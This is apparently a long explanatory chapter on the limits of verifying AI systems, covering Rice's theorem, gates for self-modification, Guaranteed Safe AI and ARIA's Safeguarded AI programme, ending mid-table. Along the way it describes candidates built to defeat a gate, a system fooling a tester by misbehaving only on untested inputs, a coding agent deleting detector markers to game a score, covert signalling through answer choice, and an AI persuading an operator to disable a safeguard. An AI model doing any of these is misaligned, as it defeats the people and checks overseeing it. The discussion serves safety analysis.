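If the gate could determine a new forecaster's behavior from its code, there would be no need to wait 96 years for the right weather. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can do this reliably for every program. His theorem is much weaker than the claim people sometimes draw from it, that nobody can verify an advanced AI system.

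### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem covers properties of what a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. "Never gives a dangerous command" is such a property, but "is shorter than 1,000 lines" is not, because two programs of different lengths can give the same outputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can take the code of any program and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether it has the property.

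The proof starts from a result of Alan Turing's. In 1936 he showed that no program can determine, for every program *M* and input *w*, whether *M* eventually stops when it runs on *w*. Now imagine a universal verifier that correctly sorts all programs into safe and unsafe, where an unsafe program gives a dangerous command for at least one input. Take any *M* and *w*, and write a new program *N* that does the following, whatever its input:

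1. Run *M* on *w* and ignore the result.
2. Give a dangerous command.

*N* is safe if *M* runs forever, because *N* then never reaches its second step, and unsafe if *M* stops. A universal verifier could therefore determine whether *M* stops by checking *N*. Turing proved that no program can do this for every *M*, so no universal verifier exists. A similar construction works for every other property the theorem covers.

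### Proving one program safe

*N* is hard to judge because its first step could be any computation. The reservoir's spillway controller is one line long, and a two-case proof establishes what it does. Rice's theorem doesn't conflict with that proof, because it rules out only a single procedure that is right about every program. For any one program, either a procedure that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which.

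Turing later described how to prove that a program stops by finding a quantity that shrinks with every step and can't shrink forever. Tools now find such proofs automatically for software like Windows device drivers, and answer "unknown" when they fail. *Rice's Theorem*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, points out that a procedure can also be right about a large class of programs, or determine what a program does in its first five steps by running it for five steps. One-sided procedures are possible too. A tester that runs a program on more and more inputs in parallel will eventually find any dangerous command, but will run forever if there is none.

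Engineers can also choose which program to verify, whereas a universal verifier must handle every program. If they can't prove that a design is safe, they can simplify it until they can.

In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued from the work of Turing and Rice that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system will harm people. Fox (2024) developed a different formalism and concluded that Rice's theorem can't in general settle such questions, even for arbitrary machines. Whichever is right, neither result prevents engineers from proving properties of a particular system they designed to make such proofs possible.

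### A candidate that does the opposite

A gate for self-modifications has to judge only the changes the system proposes, but this isn't necessarily easier than judging every program, because the system may have information about how the gate works. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) constructs, for any given gate, a candidate that uses this information to defeat it.

In their simplest model, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and scores 0 if it outputs anything else or never stops. The current version, *p*, outputs 0 and so scores 0. The gate reads the code of *p* and of a candidate, and always returns "accept" or "reject". A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

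The candidate *q* does this when given the input 0:

1. Run the gate's code on *p* and *q*.
2. If the result is "accept", output 0.
3. If the result is "reject", output 1.

Like a Gödel machine, *q* can contain a full description of its own code, so it can carry out the first step. If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and isn't an improvement, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate isn't complete. Every gate that always reaches a decision has a candidate like this. The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, provided some program scores higher than another.

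Either property is easy to achieve without the other. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete.

A gate that demands a proof of improvement is sound if its proof checker is, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many real improvements. Suppose it missed none. Take any program *M*, and let the current version be a program that runs *M* and then outputs 1. A replacement that outputs 1 immediately is an improvement exactly when *M* never stops. We could then run *M* while searching for a proof that the replacement is an improvement, and either *M* would stop or the search would find a proof. This would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can solve. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, we could list them and check the list as well, so the same contradiction would follow.

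Rejecting *q* does little harm, since *q* can only output 1. The more realistic worry is a proposer that learns what its gate checks. The coding agent that got a perfect score by deleting the markers its detector relied on was a crude example.

Making the gate unpredictable doesn't remove the limit. Suppose it flips coins and has at most a one-in-three chance of misjudging any candidate. If the gate always finishes, a second program could go through every sequence of flips, calculate the exact chance of acceptance, and accept whenever that chance is at least a half. This program would always be right without using randomness, which is impossible. Keeping the gate's code secret makes *q* harder to write, but *q* still exists, and a proposer can learn to predict a hidden gate from its decisions.

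A gate with a statistical error budget doesn't contradict the theorem, because it limits false acceptances but can still reject real improvements. The theorem applies only to fully automated gates, so it doesn't cover a gate that consults a person.

### What a time limit restores and what it hides

Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within *T* steps. The gate can run each candidate for *T* steps and check whether it outputs 1, which makes the gate both sound and complete for this bounded score. The program *q* can no longer defeat the gate. To do the opposite of what the gate decides, *q* must run the gate, which takes more than *T* steps because the gate itself runs *q* for up to *T* steps. So *q* scores 0, and the gate correctly rejects it. Moser and colleagues prove a similar result for a gate that searches through a fixed number of proposals.

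Many benchmarks already have time limits, so this is close to what developers do. But the bounded score can rise while the true score, which ignores the time limit, falls. Moser and colleagues give a series of updates in which this happens every time. With ten tasks, it goes as follows:

| Version | Correct within the limit (bounded score) | Correct but too slow | Wrong | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
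| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each update speeds up the answer to one task and breaks a correct but slow answer to another. A perfect gate for the bounded score accepts all five updates. No candidate is designed to fool the gate, and none contains a copy of it.

The series is artificial, so it shows that this kind of drift can happen but not how common it is. The reservoir's forecaster drifted in much the same way, but its hidden loss was on storms missing from the recent records rather than in answers that came too late. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally testing with a longer time limit, which would reveal the lost answers. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

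### Whether safety can last while behaviour changes

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues for a much stronger conclusion, that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can be certified to remain safe.

Let Φ be the procedure by which a system modifies itself, so that Φ(*x*) is the version that comes after *x*. He asks whether a modification preserves the system's status, meaning that *x* and Φ(*x*) are either both safe or both unsafe. He assumes that what Φ(*x*) computes depends only on what *x* computes, not on how *x*'s code is written. Whether Φ preserves a program's status then also depends only on what the program computes. If Φ preserves the status of some programs but not others, then by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide in every case whether it does.

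This theorem is correct, but he draws two conclusions from it that go too far. One is that no algorithm, even if told that the current version is safe, can decide whether the next one will be. His own example is a counterexample. In it, a program is "safe" if it gives an output for every input, and Φ changes a program so that it can give an output only for the input 0. If the current version is safe, the next one never is, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is correct. The hard part is determining whether the current version is safe.

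The conclusion does hold for some other procedures. Suppose "safe" means outputting 1 on the input 0, and each new version runs the previous version on the input 1 before answering anything. A safe version then has a safe successor only if it stops on the input 1, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops on that input.

He also concludes that lasting certification requires the system's behaviour to stop changing. A counterexample is a gate that accepts a new version only with a proof that it meets the specification. If the first version meets the specification and the proof checker is sound, every later version meets it too, even if the behaviour changes every time.

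Gumbau Mezquita's theorem doesn't apply to this gate, because it assumes that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. He accepts that a system restricted to certain modifications may escape the theorem, though it would be less able to improve. But he wouldn't call such a system general, because he defines "general" as free to modify itself in any way, so his conclusion is partly a matter of definition. He also objects that re-checking a system after each change isn't guaranteed, in general, to give the right answer. But if a sound checker verifies the proof before the change is installed, that guarantee does hold for the property it checks.

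However, this restriction means the system must reject every safe change that it can't prove safe. It also has no protection against harms that the specification omits, and it must either keep its current proof checker or find a way around the Löbian obstacle.

Gumbau Mezquita also shows that a system can fool a tester forever. If the tester tries the inputs from 0 to *t* at stage *t*, the system can behave well on those inputs and badly on all the rest, then extend its good behaviour by one input before the next test. The same strategy works against any tester that sees only outputs and tries a finite number of inputs each time, if the system knows which inputs are coming. A design proof doesn't have this limit because it is based on the code, which would contain the instruction to misbehave after input *t*.

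### Systems that always stop

Another way around Rice's theorem is to allow only systems that are certain to stop. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, point out that an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input. If the input is *L* bits long, a verifier can run the network on all 2*ᴸ* inputs and pass each output to a judge function, a program that approves or rejects it. The network is aligned, in their sense, if the judge approves every output.

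Checking every possible input is possible in principle but soon becomes impractical as inputs get longer. For 80-bit inputs, a million computers that each checked a billion inputs a second would need about 38 years.

Even for programs that always stop, no general method can decide which are safe unless the length of their input is limited. For example, a program could read a number *n*, run another program *M* for *n* steps, and give a dangerous command if *M* has stopped by then. This program always finishes, but whether it ever gives the command depends on whether *M* ever stops, which is undecidable in general. If the input length is limited, *n* has a maximum, and a verifier can try every value.

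Melo and colleagues also warn that an agent can run forever even if its language model always finishes its answer, because the agent can keep calling the model in a loop. They suggest a counter that forces the whole system to stop after a set number of steps.

Their more practical proposal is a filter that runs the judge function on each output before releasing it and replaces any rejected output with one that passes, so nobody has to verify the model. The filter resembles the reservoir's shield, and it can be no more reliable than the judge function. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining this function is the main difficulty, and that a system made to stop can still be misaligned.

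Gumbau Mezquita replies that a verifier can check one fixed, finite system, but a self-modifying system might next become any of infinitely many finite systems. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can tell which logical sentences are true in all finite structures. For any program *M*, we can write a sentence that describes a complete run of *M* and is true in some finite structure exactly when *M* stops, so such an algorithm would solve Turing's problem. Gumbau Mezquita adds that even a single finite system can take impossibly long to check.

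He is right about how much computation it takes to check a system exhaustively. But Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out only a single method that can certify a property for every finite system, with no limit on size. A gate can instead check each new version when it arrives, and a computer with fixed memory can hold only finitely many versions. The filter doesn't need these checks, because it works for any model that stops, however much it has changed, as long as the system can't modify the filter.

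### Predictors that nobody can prove powerful

Proving that a system is capable can be harder than proving that it is safe. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) found a limit on proving the capability of predictors, which are programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, it never guesses wrong. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.

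No computable predictor learns every sequence that a program can generate. For any such predictor, we can write a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each digit it predicts. The resulting sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor, so a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to *n* must have a complexity of at least about *n*. Legg showed that such predictors exist for every *n* and don't have to be much more complex than that.

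He then showed that, once *n* is large enough, a given formal system can't prove that any particular predictor is this powerful. Suppose it could for *n* = 1,000,000. We could write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first proof that a particular predictor has this power, and outputs that predictor. The program needs only the rules of the formal system, search code, and the number *n*, so it might be a few thousand bits long. The predictor it outputs would then have a complexity of at most a few thousand bits. But a predictor this powerful needs a complexity of about a million bits, so no such proof can exist if what the system proves about predictors is true. Legg estimated that reasonable formal systems reach this limit when *n* is around 1,000.

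The theorem doesn't rule out safety proofs like the one for the reservoir's shield, which holds for any forecaster, good or bad. It matters more for a Gödel machine, which could find an extremely powerful general predictor but be unable to prove how powerful that predictor is.

The sequences that cause the problem are also very unusual. Legg proved that one simple but extremely slow predictor learns every sequence whose *n*th digit takes fewer than 2*ⁿ* steps to generate for all but finitely many *n*. A sequence that defeats this predictor must therefore reach or exceed that limit infinitely often, and for the 300th digit the limit is already about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps. These sequences give no reason to think that a forecaster for an actual river is beyond proof, although the lack of a correct axiom about the weather may still prevent one.

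### A system that is safe, trusted and general

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) all at once. The result depends on their unusual definitions:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may decline to answer.
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
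- A system is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The proof uses a program much like the candidate that defeats every gate. Suppose a system *A* judges whether programs always stop, and *A* always gives an answer, even if it is "don't know". The program *G* runs *A* on *G*'s own code. If *A* answers that *G* always stops, *G* loops forever. Otherwise *G* stops at once.

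If *A* is safe, it can't answer that *G* stops, because giving that answer would make it false. So *A* gives some other answer, and *G* stops. People who trust *A* can follow this reasoning and conclude that *G* stops, but *A* can never give that answer, so it isn't an AGI. Retraining *A* to answer correctly about *G* doesn't help, because the retrained system will have a new *G* of its own.

Safety in this sense has little to do with harm. A system that correctly explained how to build a bomb would count as safe, as would one that failed to warn of a flood because it answered "don't know". Trust means that people may use *A*'s safety as a premise in their proofs. It is not a property of *A* itself. If *A* is not in fact safe, their proof doesn't establish that *G* stops. *A* could itself prove the statement "if *A* is safe, then *G* stops", but it can't prove that *G* stops without that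 assumption.

The result also doesn't show that humans reason better than machines. A second AI system that trusted *A* could solve the problem as easily as a person could. People can also be in *A*'s position. Suppose someone who never says anything false is asked, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" She can't truthfully answer "yes" or "no", so she says nothing. An onlooker who trusts her can work out that the correct answer is "no". Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior in general.

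The limit also holds under weaker assumptions. In one version, *A* may give its answers with various probabilities, which must be within 0.25 of the true ones. *A* still always declines to answer about some program that provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99. In another version, the question is whether a program stops within *T* steps. For one particular program, *A* needs almost *T* steps to answer, while people who trust *A* have a proof whose length doesn't depend on *T*. The problem therefore isn't limited to programs that might run forever.

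Panigrahy and Sharan note that a safe and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also speculate that programs that call an AI system about themselves may become plausible as these systems become more general. If *A* were part of a gate for self-modifications, it might receive such a program as a candidate. A gate that treated "don't know" as a rejection would miss any improvement the candidate offered, but it would not accept anything based on a false claim.

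## Guarantees about effects in the outside world

The theorem about the reservoir's shield covered the water as well as the controller's commands because the engineers had stated how fast the river could rise. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed the same approach for AI systems in general. The 17 co-authors include Tegmark and two of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in powerful systems. For example, evaluators spent several months examining ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

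### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues define a Guaranteed Safe AI system as one with a quantitative guarantee that depends on three components: a world model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier. The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The AI can remain a black box if the verifier checks its outputs, as the reservoir's shield checks the controller's commands.

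The framework covers a range of approaches, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component separately:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
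| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few simple properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic that uses neural networks to recognise some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI wrote and humans audited | The same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
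| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same coverage, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | Proved upper bound on the chance of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

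They think strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8 or above. The levels rank approaches by how much safety each would provide if it worked, so a high level doesn't mean that a guarantee is useful. The original theorem about the spillway controller held whatever the river did, which puts its world model at Level 5, but the theorem didn't cover the water. The shield's model of the river would be at Level 3, because experts can audit it but nobody has derived it from physics, and it led to a theorem about flooding.

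The paper's examples also differ greatly in difficulty. An AI that translates programs from one language to another needs a world model of only the inputs a program may receive and what an attacker can do. An AI that designs interventions to stabilise the climate would need a model of how the whole climate responds.

### What a certificate guarantees

Suppose the reservoir's engineers receive a certificate that the chance of an overflow in the next year is at most one in a million, according to their world model. Write *M* for the model, π for the current version of the system, *H* for the harm that the specification describes, and *T* for the period covered. The certificate then establishes that

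P*ₘ*(*H* occurs within *T*, if π is in control) ≤ *x*,

where the subscript means that the probability comes from *M*. If the harm *H* is an overflow, the bound doesn't cover a town that floods because the spillway opened. It also doesn't cover the next version of the system, or the year after next.

The probability of an overflow at the real dam may be higher than *x* if the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each of *n* steps, a system that never violates its specification in the model will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)*ⁿ*. This is the same as Yudkowsky's formula for accumulating risk. With hourly steps and an ε of one in 100,000, this lower bound is about 91.6% over a year. Lowering *x* from one in a million to zero would make almost no difference, because nearly all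 the remaining risk comes from possible errors in the model. The value of ε also has to be estimated, because a proof about the model can't establish how likely the model is to be wrong.

Engineers can often make a model more reliable by making it less precise. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework by one of its proponents, calls this sound overapproximation. The model describes a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to prove the bound for all of them. If the real river behaves like any member of the set, the bound holds for the real river too. For example, the shield's assumption that the water rises by at most 4 metres covers every pattern of rainfall that stays within that limit. Widening the set reduces the number of actions the verifier can approve.

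The same post recommends a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a cautious backup when they disagree. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objected that monitoring would be pointless if we had a guarantee, but the guarantee is conditional, and a monitor can show that the condition has failed. A harder problem is that the monitor may detect the error too late. If the water has risen by more than 4 metres with the spillway open, the monitor will correctly report the error, but the controller will have no safer command left.

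Certificates can also expire. A system might have permission to run for a limited time and then have to shut down or enter a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

An untrusted AI might also use its choice among acceptable answers to pass information, perhaps to an accomplice. If 1,024 spillway schedules all meet the specification, choosing one can convey ten bits. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

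### What a superintelligent AI could not do

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made the stronger claim that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible". They therefore wanted to build proof checks into the machines an AI would need to cause harm. Each program would carry a proof that running it meets a specification, and chips would not run programs without one. A drone or a laboratory machine would have a "provable contract", a rule that secure hardware checks before each action. A "provable meta-contract" would limit how anyone could change these rules, for example by requiring a particular voting procedure. In a self-improving system, changes to the safeguards themselves would have to satisfy this meta-contract.

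One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to make it, and spreads it with drones. Under their plan, the AI would produce only designs that were provably safe for humans, and neither the DNA synthesis machine nor the drones would operate without a proof of safety, so the attackers would have to get past every check.

Greater intelligence doesn't help anyone prove a falsehood, as Tegmark and Omohundro say, provided the axioms are consistent and the checker is sound. But an attacker may be able to make one of the proof's assumptions false, as a rowhammer attack does. Tegmark and Omohundro would respond by extending the proofs down to the physics of the hardware, and by designing devices that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them. People would still have to confirm that the factory built the device that the proof describes.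 The reply to critics suggests using cryptographic authentication for this, but acknowledges that it also depends on trusting the hardware.

The claim is most convincing for rules that are easy to state. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that a rule against logging in to a computer without valid credentials is easy to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues add the example of chips that stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time. Specifying these rules does not require a definition of harm or a model of human biology.

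Omohundro has also argued that designing for proof is unavoidable, because Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any safety property a system has can be proved. But the theorem covers only statements that are true in every structure satisfying the axioms, and a system can be safe even if its safety doesn't follow from the axioms. For example, suppose a program searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and floods the valley only if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is safe, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem they can't prove that it is. Engineers would rarely want such a program, so Omohundro's better argument is that they should choose designs they can verify.

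### Whether anyone can model a virus in a human body

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that proofs of this kind are unattainable for the most serious AI threats. He noted that no existing drone or DNA synthesis machine comes with a proof that it can't cause harm. The closest real example he gave was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers formally verified properties of the onboard software, but not the physical landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

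Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would be much harder. Dickson argued that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect someone is to simulate the virus and the whole body, possibly over years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, which was about the limit of what anyone could do. Simulating the human body's roughly 36 trillion cells for a year would take nearly 10¹⁸ times as much computation, even if every cell were that simple and none of them interacted. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. When scientists at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, the data for a whole brain would fill 1.4 million petabytes.

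Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, made the same objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said requiring synthesis machines to prove DNA safe amounted to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Omohundro replied that physicists already know the laws governing everything in ordinary human experience, and that a proof doesn't have to simulate what it describes. His example was a weight on a spring. Without friction, its total energy,

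*E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²,

never changes, where *m* is the mass, *v* the speed, *k* the stiffness of the spring and *x* the distance from the resting point. Since the first term can't be negative, *x* can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*). If *k* is 100 newtons per metre and the energy is at most 2 joules, the weight will stay within 20 centimetres of its resting point forever. Nobody needs to know where it started.

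This answers part of Dickson's objection, since a bound can need far less data than an exact prediction. But nobody knows a comparable law that separates harmless viruses from dangerous ones. Another participant in the discussion doubted that even an expert could use quantum field theory alone to work out how water freezes under pressure. Engineers usually rely on measurements of materials rather than derivations from fundamental laws.

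Omohundro also pointed to bridges, which engineers build confidently using well-tested design rules. A proof checker could confirm that an AI's bridge design follows those rules. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with a failure rate below 0.4% per decade after engineers understood the theory better. The comparison shows how valuable a good model can be. But engineers trust their design rules because of many years of building bridges, and nobody has similar experience with viruses designed by AI.

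*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a sound overapproximation for viruses. A verifier would check every pairing of a protein that the virus encodes with a protein on the surface of human cells, and would pass the virus only if no pair could let it into a cell. This test would also block some useful gene therapies, but it would require modeling only a tiny patch of cell membrane rather than predicting an illness.

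The proposal makes the problem much smaller but leaves gaps. Some viruses, such as herpes simplex, enter cells using several proteins together, so checking pairs might miss them. Dickson also mentions that someone could insert harmful DNA directly into a human cell. According to the post, the full plan, which includes preparing antibodies against the threats it can't exclude, is too hard for current technology.

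A commenter on Dickson's post thought he had attacked the wrong proposal, because Dalrymple and colleagues write of machines that provably can't make "certain pathogens". A program can compare each order with a list of known pathogens, and engineers could prove that it rejects every match. But an AI could design a virus that isn't on the list. Dickson's objection applies to Tegmark and Omohundro's request for proofs that designs are safe for humans, and to another example in the framework paper, which asks for a bound on the risk of any given sequence.

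Dickson also thought the framework's supporters were promising a failure rate of zero. According to the reply, they were not, since a certificate may instead prove that the chance of failure is at most 1%, or give a bound that becomes reliable only with enough computation. A proved 1% bound is more than an estimate, but for a biological system it would still depend on a sound model of that system.

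### Harm that depends on people

Some harms are hard to define. Dickson gives the example of a chatbot that must not spread misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, and the chatbot's developers can't know where its answers will end up. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and consider instead requiring that an AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but that would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. A measurable substitute for harm might work in ordinary situations but fail once an AI optimises against it.

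*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the framework doesn't suit chatbots. It is meant for fields that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, where a specification can list the states a system must avoid. However, the post also says the framework is for AI systems able to exploit human psychology. A commenter asked how anyone could construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, meaning a model that covers every way people might behave.

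Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by a set of possible behaviours, without assigning a probability to each. But if the AI might persuade the reservoir's operator to do anything, the set has to include switching off the shield, and no proof can rule out a flood. The engineers could restore the guarantee by limiting what people can do as well as what the AI can do, so that no one person can switch off the shield.

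Hatfield-Dodds objected to the framework as a whole: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He argued that someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and he would rather people spent the time examining the threats directly. The reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit, so others can inspect them.

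Moving the problem helps when the new version is easier to check. The engineers can compare "the river rises by at most 4 metres" with flood records and the size of the valley, but they can't confirm by inspecting a neural network that it will never flood the valley. For a new virus or a persuasive chatbot, nobody has yet found an assumption that is both easier to check and strong enough for a proof.

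Hatfield-Dodds also argued that verified software won't replace machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Tegmark described a case where verified software did replace a neural network, but the task was addition, which people already knew how to specify. An automated tool extracted a program from a network that had learned to add numbers, and the researchers proved that the program adds any numbers correctly.

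### Bounding harm while the model is still learning

If experts can't write the world model, the system may have to learn it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) studies how to bound the chance of harm before that learning is complete. Its system gives each of many theories of the world a prior probability, then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of those that predict the observations well. To judge an action, the system looks for a theory that is still plausible and predicts a high chance of harm.

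Suppose the reservoir's engineers have two theories about heavy rain on melting snow. Under the calm theory, which has a prior probability of 95%, such a storm has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a surge that would overflow the dam if the spillway were closed. Under the surge theory, which has a prior of 5%, the chance is 50%. Several dry years leave these probabilities unchanged, because both theories predict dry years equally well. When a storm arrives, the average chance of a surge is

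0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 2.6%.

If the engineers accept risks of up to 3%, a system that uses the average would let the controller keep the spillway closed, but one that uses the most pessimistic plausible theory would calculate a 50% risk and open it.

To turn this into a guarantee, we need to know when a theory has become too improbable to matter. Let τ\* be the true theory and *w* its prior probability. Bad luck can make τ\* look unlikely for a while. But if the observations really come from τ\*, the reciprocal of its probability never rises on average. Ville's theorem, which also limited false acceptances by the betting gate, then implies that with probability at least 1 − δ, the probability of τ\* never falls below δ*w*. So, with that probability and at every moment,

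P(harm | action, τ\*) ≤ max P(harm | action, τ),

where the maximum is over every theory τ whose current probability is at least δ*w*.

If δ is 1% and the engineers use the smaller prior, 5%, for *w*, they can ignore any theory whose probability falls below one in 2,000. Each storm without a surge roughly halves the odds of the surge theory, so the engineers could drop it after seven such storms in a row, and the system stays cautious until then.

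Unlike the PAC bounds, this bound doesn't require independent observations. It also holds when the system's actions affect what it observes, as long as the theories account for those actions. It therefore suits a system that keeps changing its behaviour.

The bound's main assumption is that the true theory is among those considered. If a landslide into the reservoir could also cause a surge and neither theory includes landslides, the bound no longer guarantees anything. More data may not help, because the system can become almost certain of whichever wrong theory fits best. The engineers can add more theories, but each then tends to get a smaller prior. If the true theory's prior might be as low as 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the system has to consider even very improbable theories at first and may block almost every action.

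Large sets of theories also make the calculation harder. Dalrymple and colleagues note that exact Bayesian learning is usually too slow and suggest training neural networks to approximate the probabilities. The system would then rely on a learned component to decide which theories are still plausible, and it would be modifying its own safeguard if it retrained that component.

### Where the Safeguarded AI programme stands

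Dickson accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems, and it has. He doubted that AI would help enough with models and specifications before the most dangerous systems arrived. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, is testing the more hopeful view in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The programme, whose first director was Dalrymple, began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027.

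According to ARIA (2025), the original aim was to show how to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would identify and reduce the safety risks of other AI agents. ARIA hoped to demonstrate AI doing valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This demonstration might persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

ARIA has since changed most of this plan. In November 2025, its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* explained that frontier AI had advanced so quickly that improving the mathematical tools made more sense than training specialised AI systems to use them. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved its £18 million into the tools. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. A reason, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, is that events had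 disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. This undermines the original plan because a gatekeeper offers little protection if people can use equally powerful AI without it. Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework paper, is now the director, and Dalrymple is a technical adviser. He once called himself "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. He has since lowered his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe to 5% and become more interested in whether AI systems could recognise moral truths and cooperate because of them.

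The programme now aims to produce an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. Its researchers want a common mathematical language for systems that combine software, physical processes and chance. They also want a database that can require a proof before it stores a claim, and better ways for people to review what the agents write. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. Dickson has a similar view of where the difficulty lies, but Ammann is more optimistic that AI can help.

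The results so far are mostly groundwork. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed several of the theory projects as closed and others as continuing. One applied team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and identified promising applications for guaranteed AI. It is now working with companies to build and test those applications.

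For cybersecurity, ARIA is funding teams to build and verify critical components, and it invited teams to attack such components. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified software, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real systems such as a crewed helicopter. She hopes to extend ARIA's work later to energy, transport and medical devices. For now, ARIA's programme focuses on software, where engineers can write a much more accurate world model than for a river or a human body.

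## How much confidence a proof adds and whether to require one

Ammann and Dickson both expect specifications and assumptions to cause more trouble than proofs, and simple arithmetic points the same way. If a system with a design proof causes harm, at least one of these must be true:

- The specification left out something that mattered.
- One of the proof's assumptions was false.
- The proof was flawed.
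- A learned component exceeded the bound on its errors.
- The system met its specification, and the harm was a risk that the specification permits.

As with the budget for false acceptances, the chance of harm is at most the sum of these five chances.

### Adding up the doubts

Suppose the reservoir's shield reads the water level from a camera, using a small neural network. The engineers have left room for misreadings up to a certain size, and they are 99.9% confident that the network stays within it. With invented figures for the shield's whole working life, the sum might look like this:

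| What could go wrong | With the proof | With a perfect proof | Without a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification omits a harm | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| An assumption is false | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| The proof is flawed, or there is none and the design violates the specification | 0.01% | 0% | 30% |
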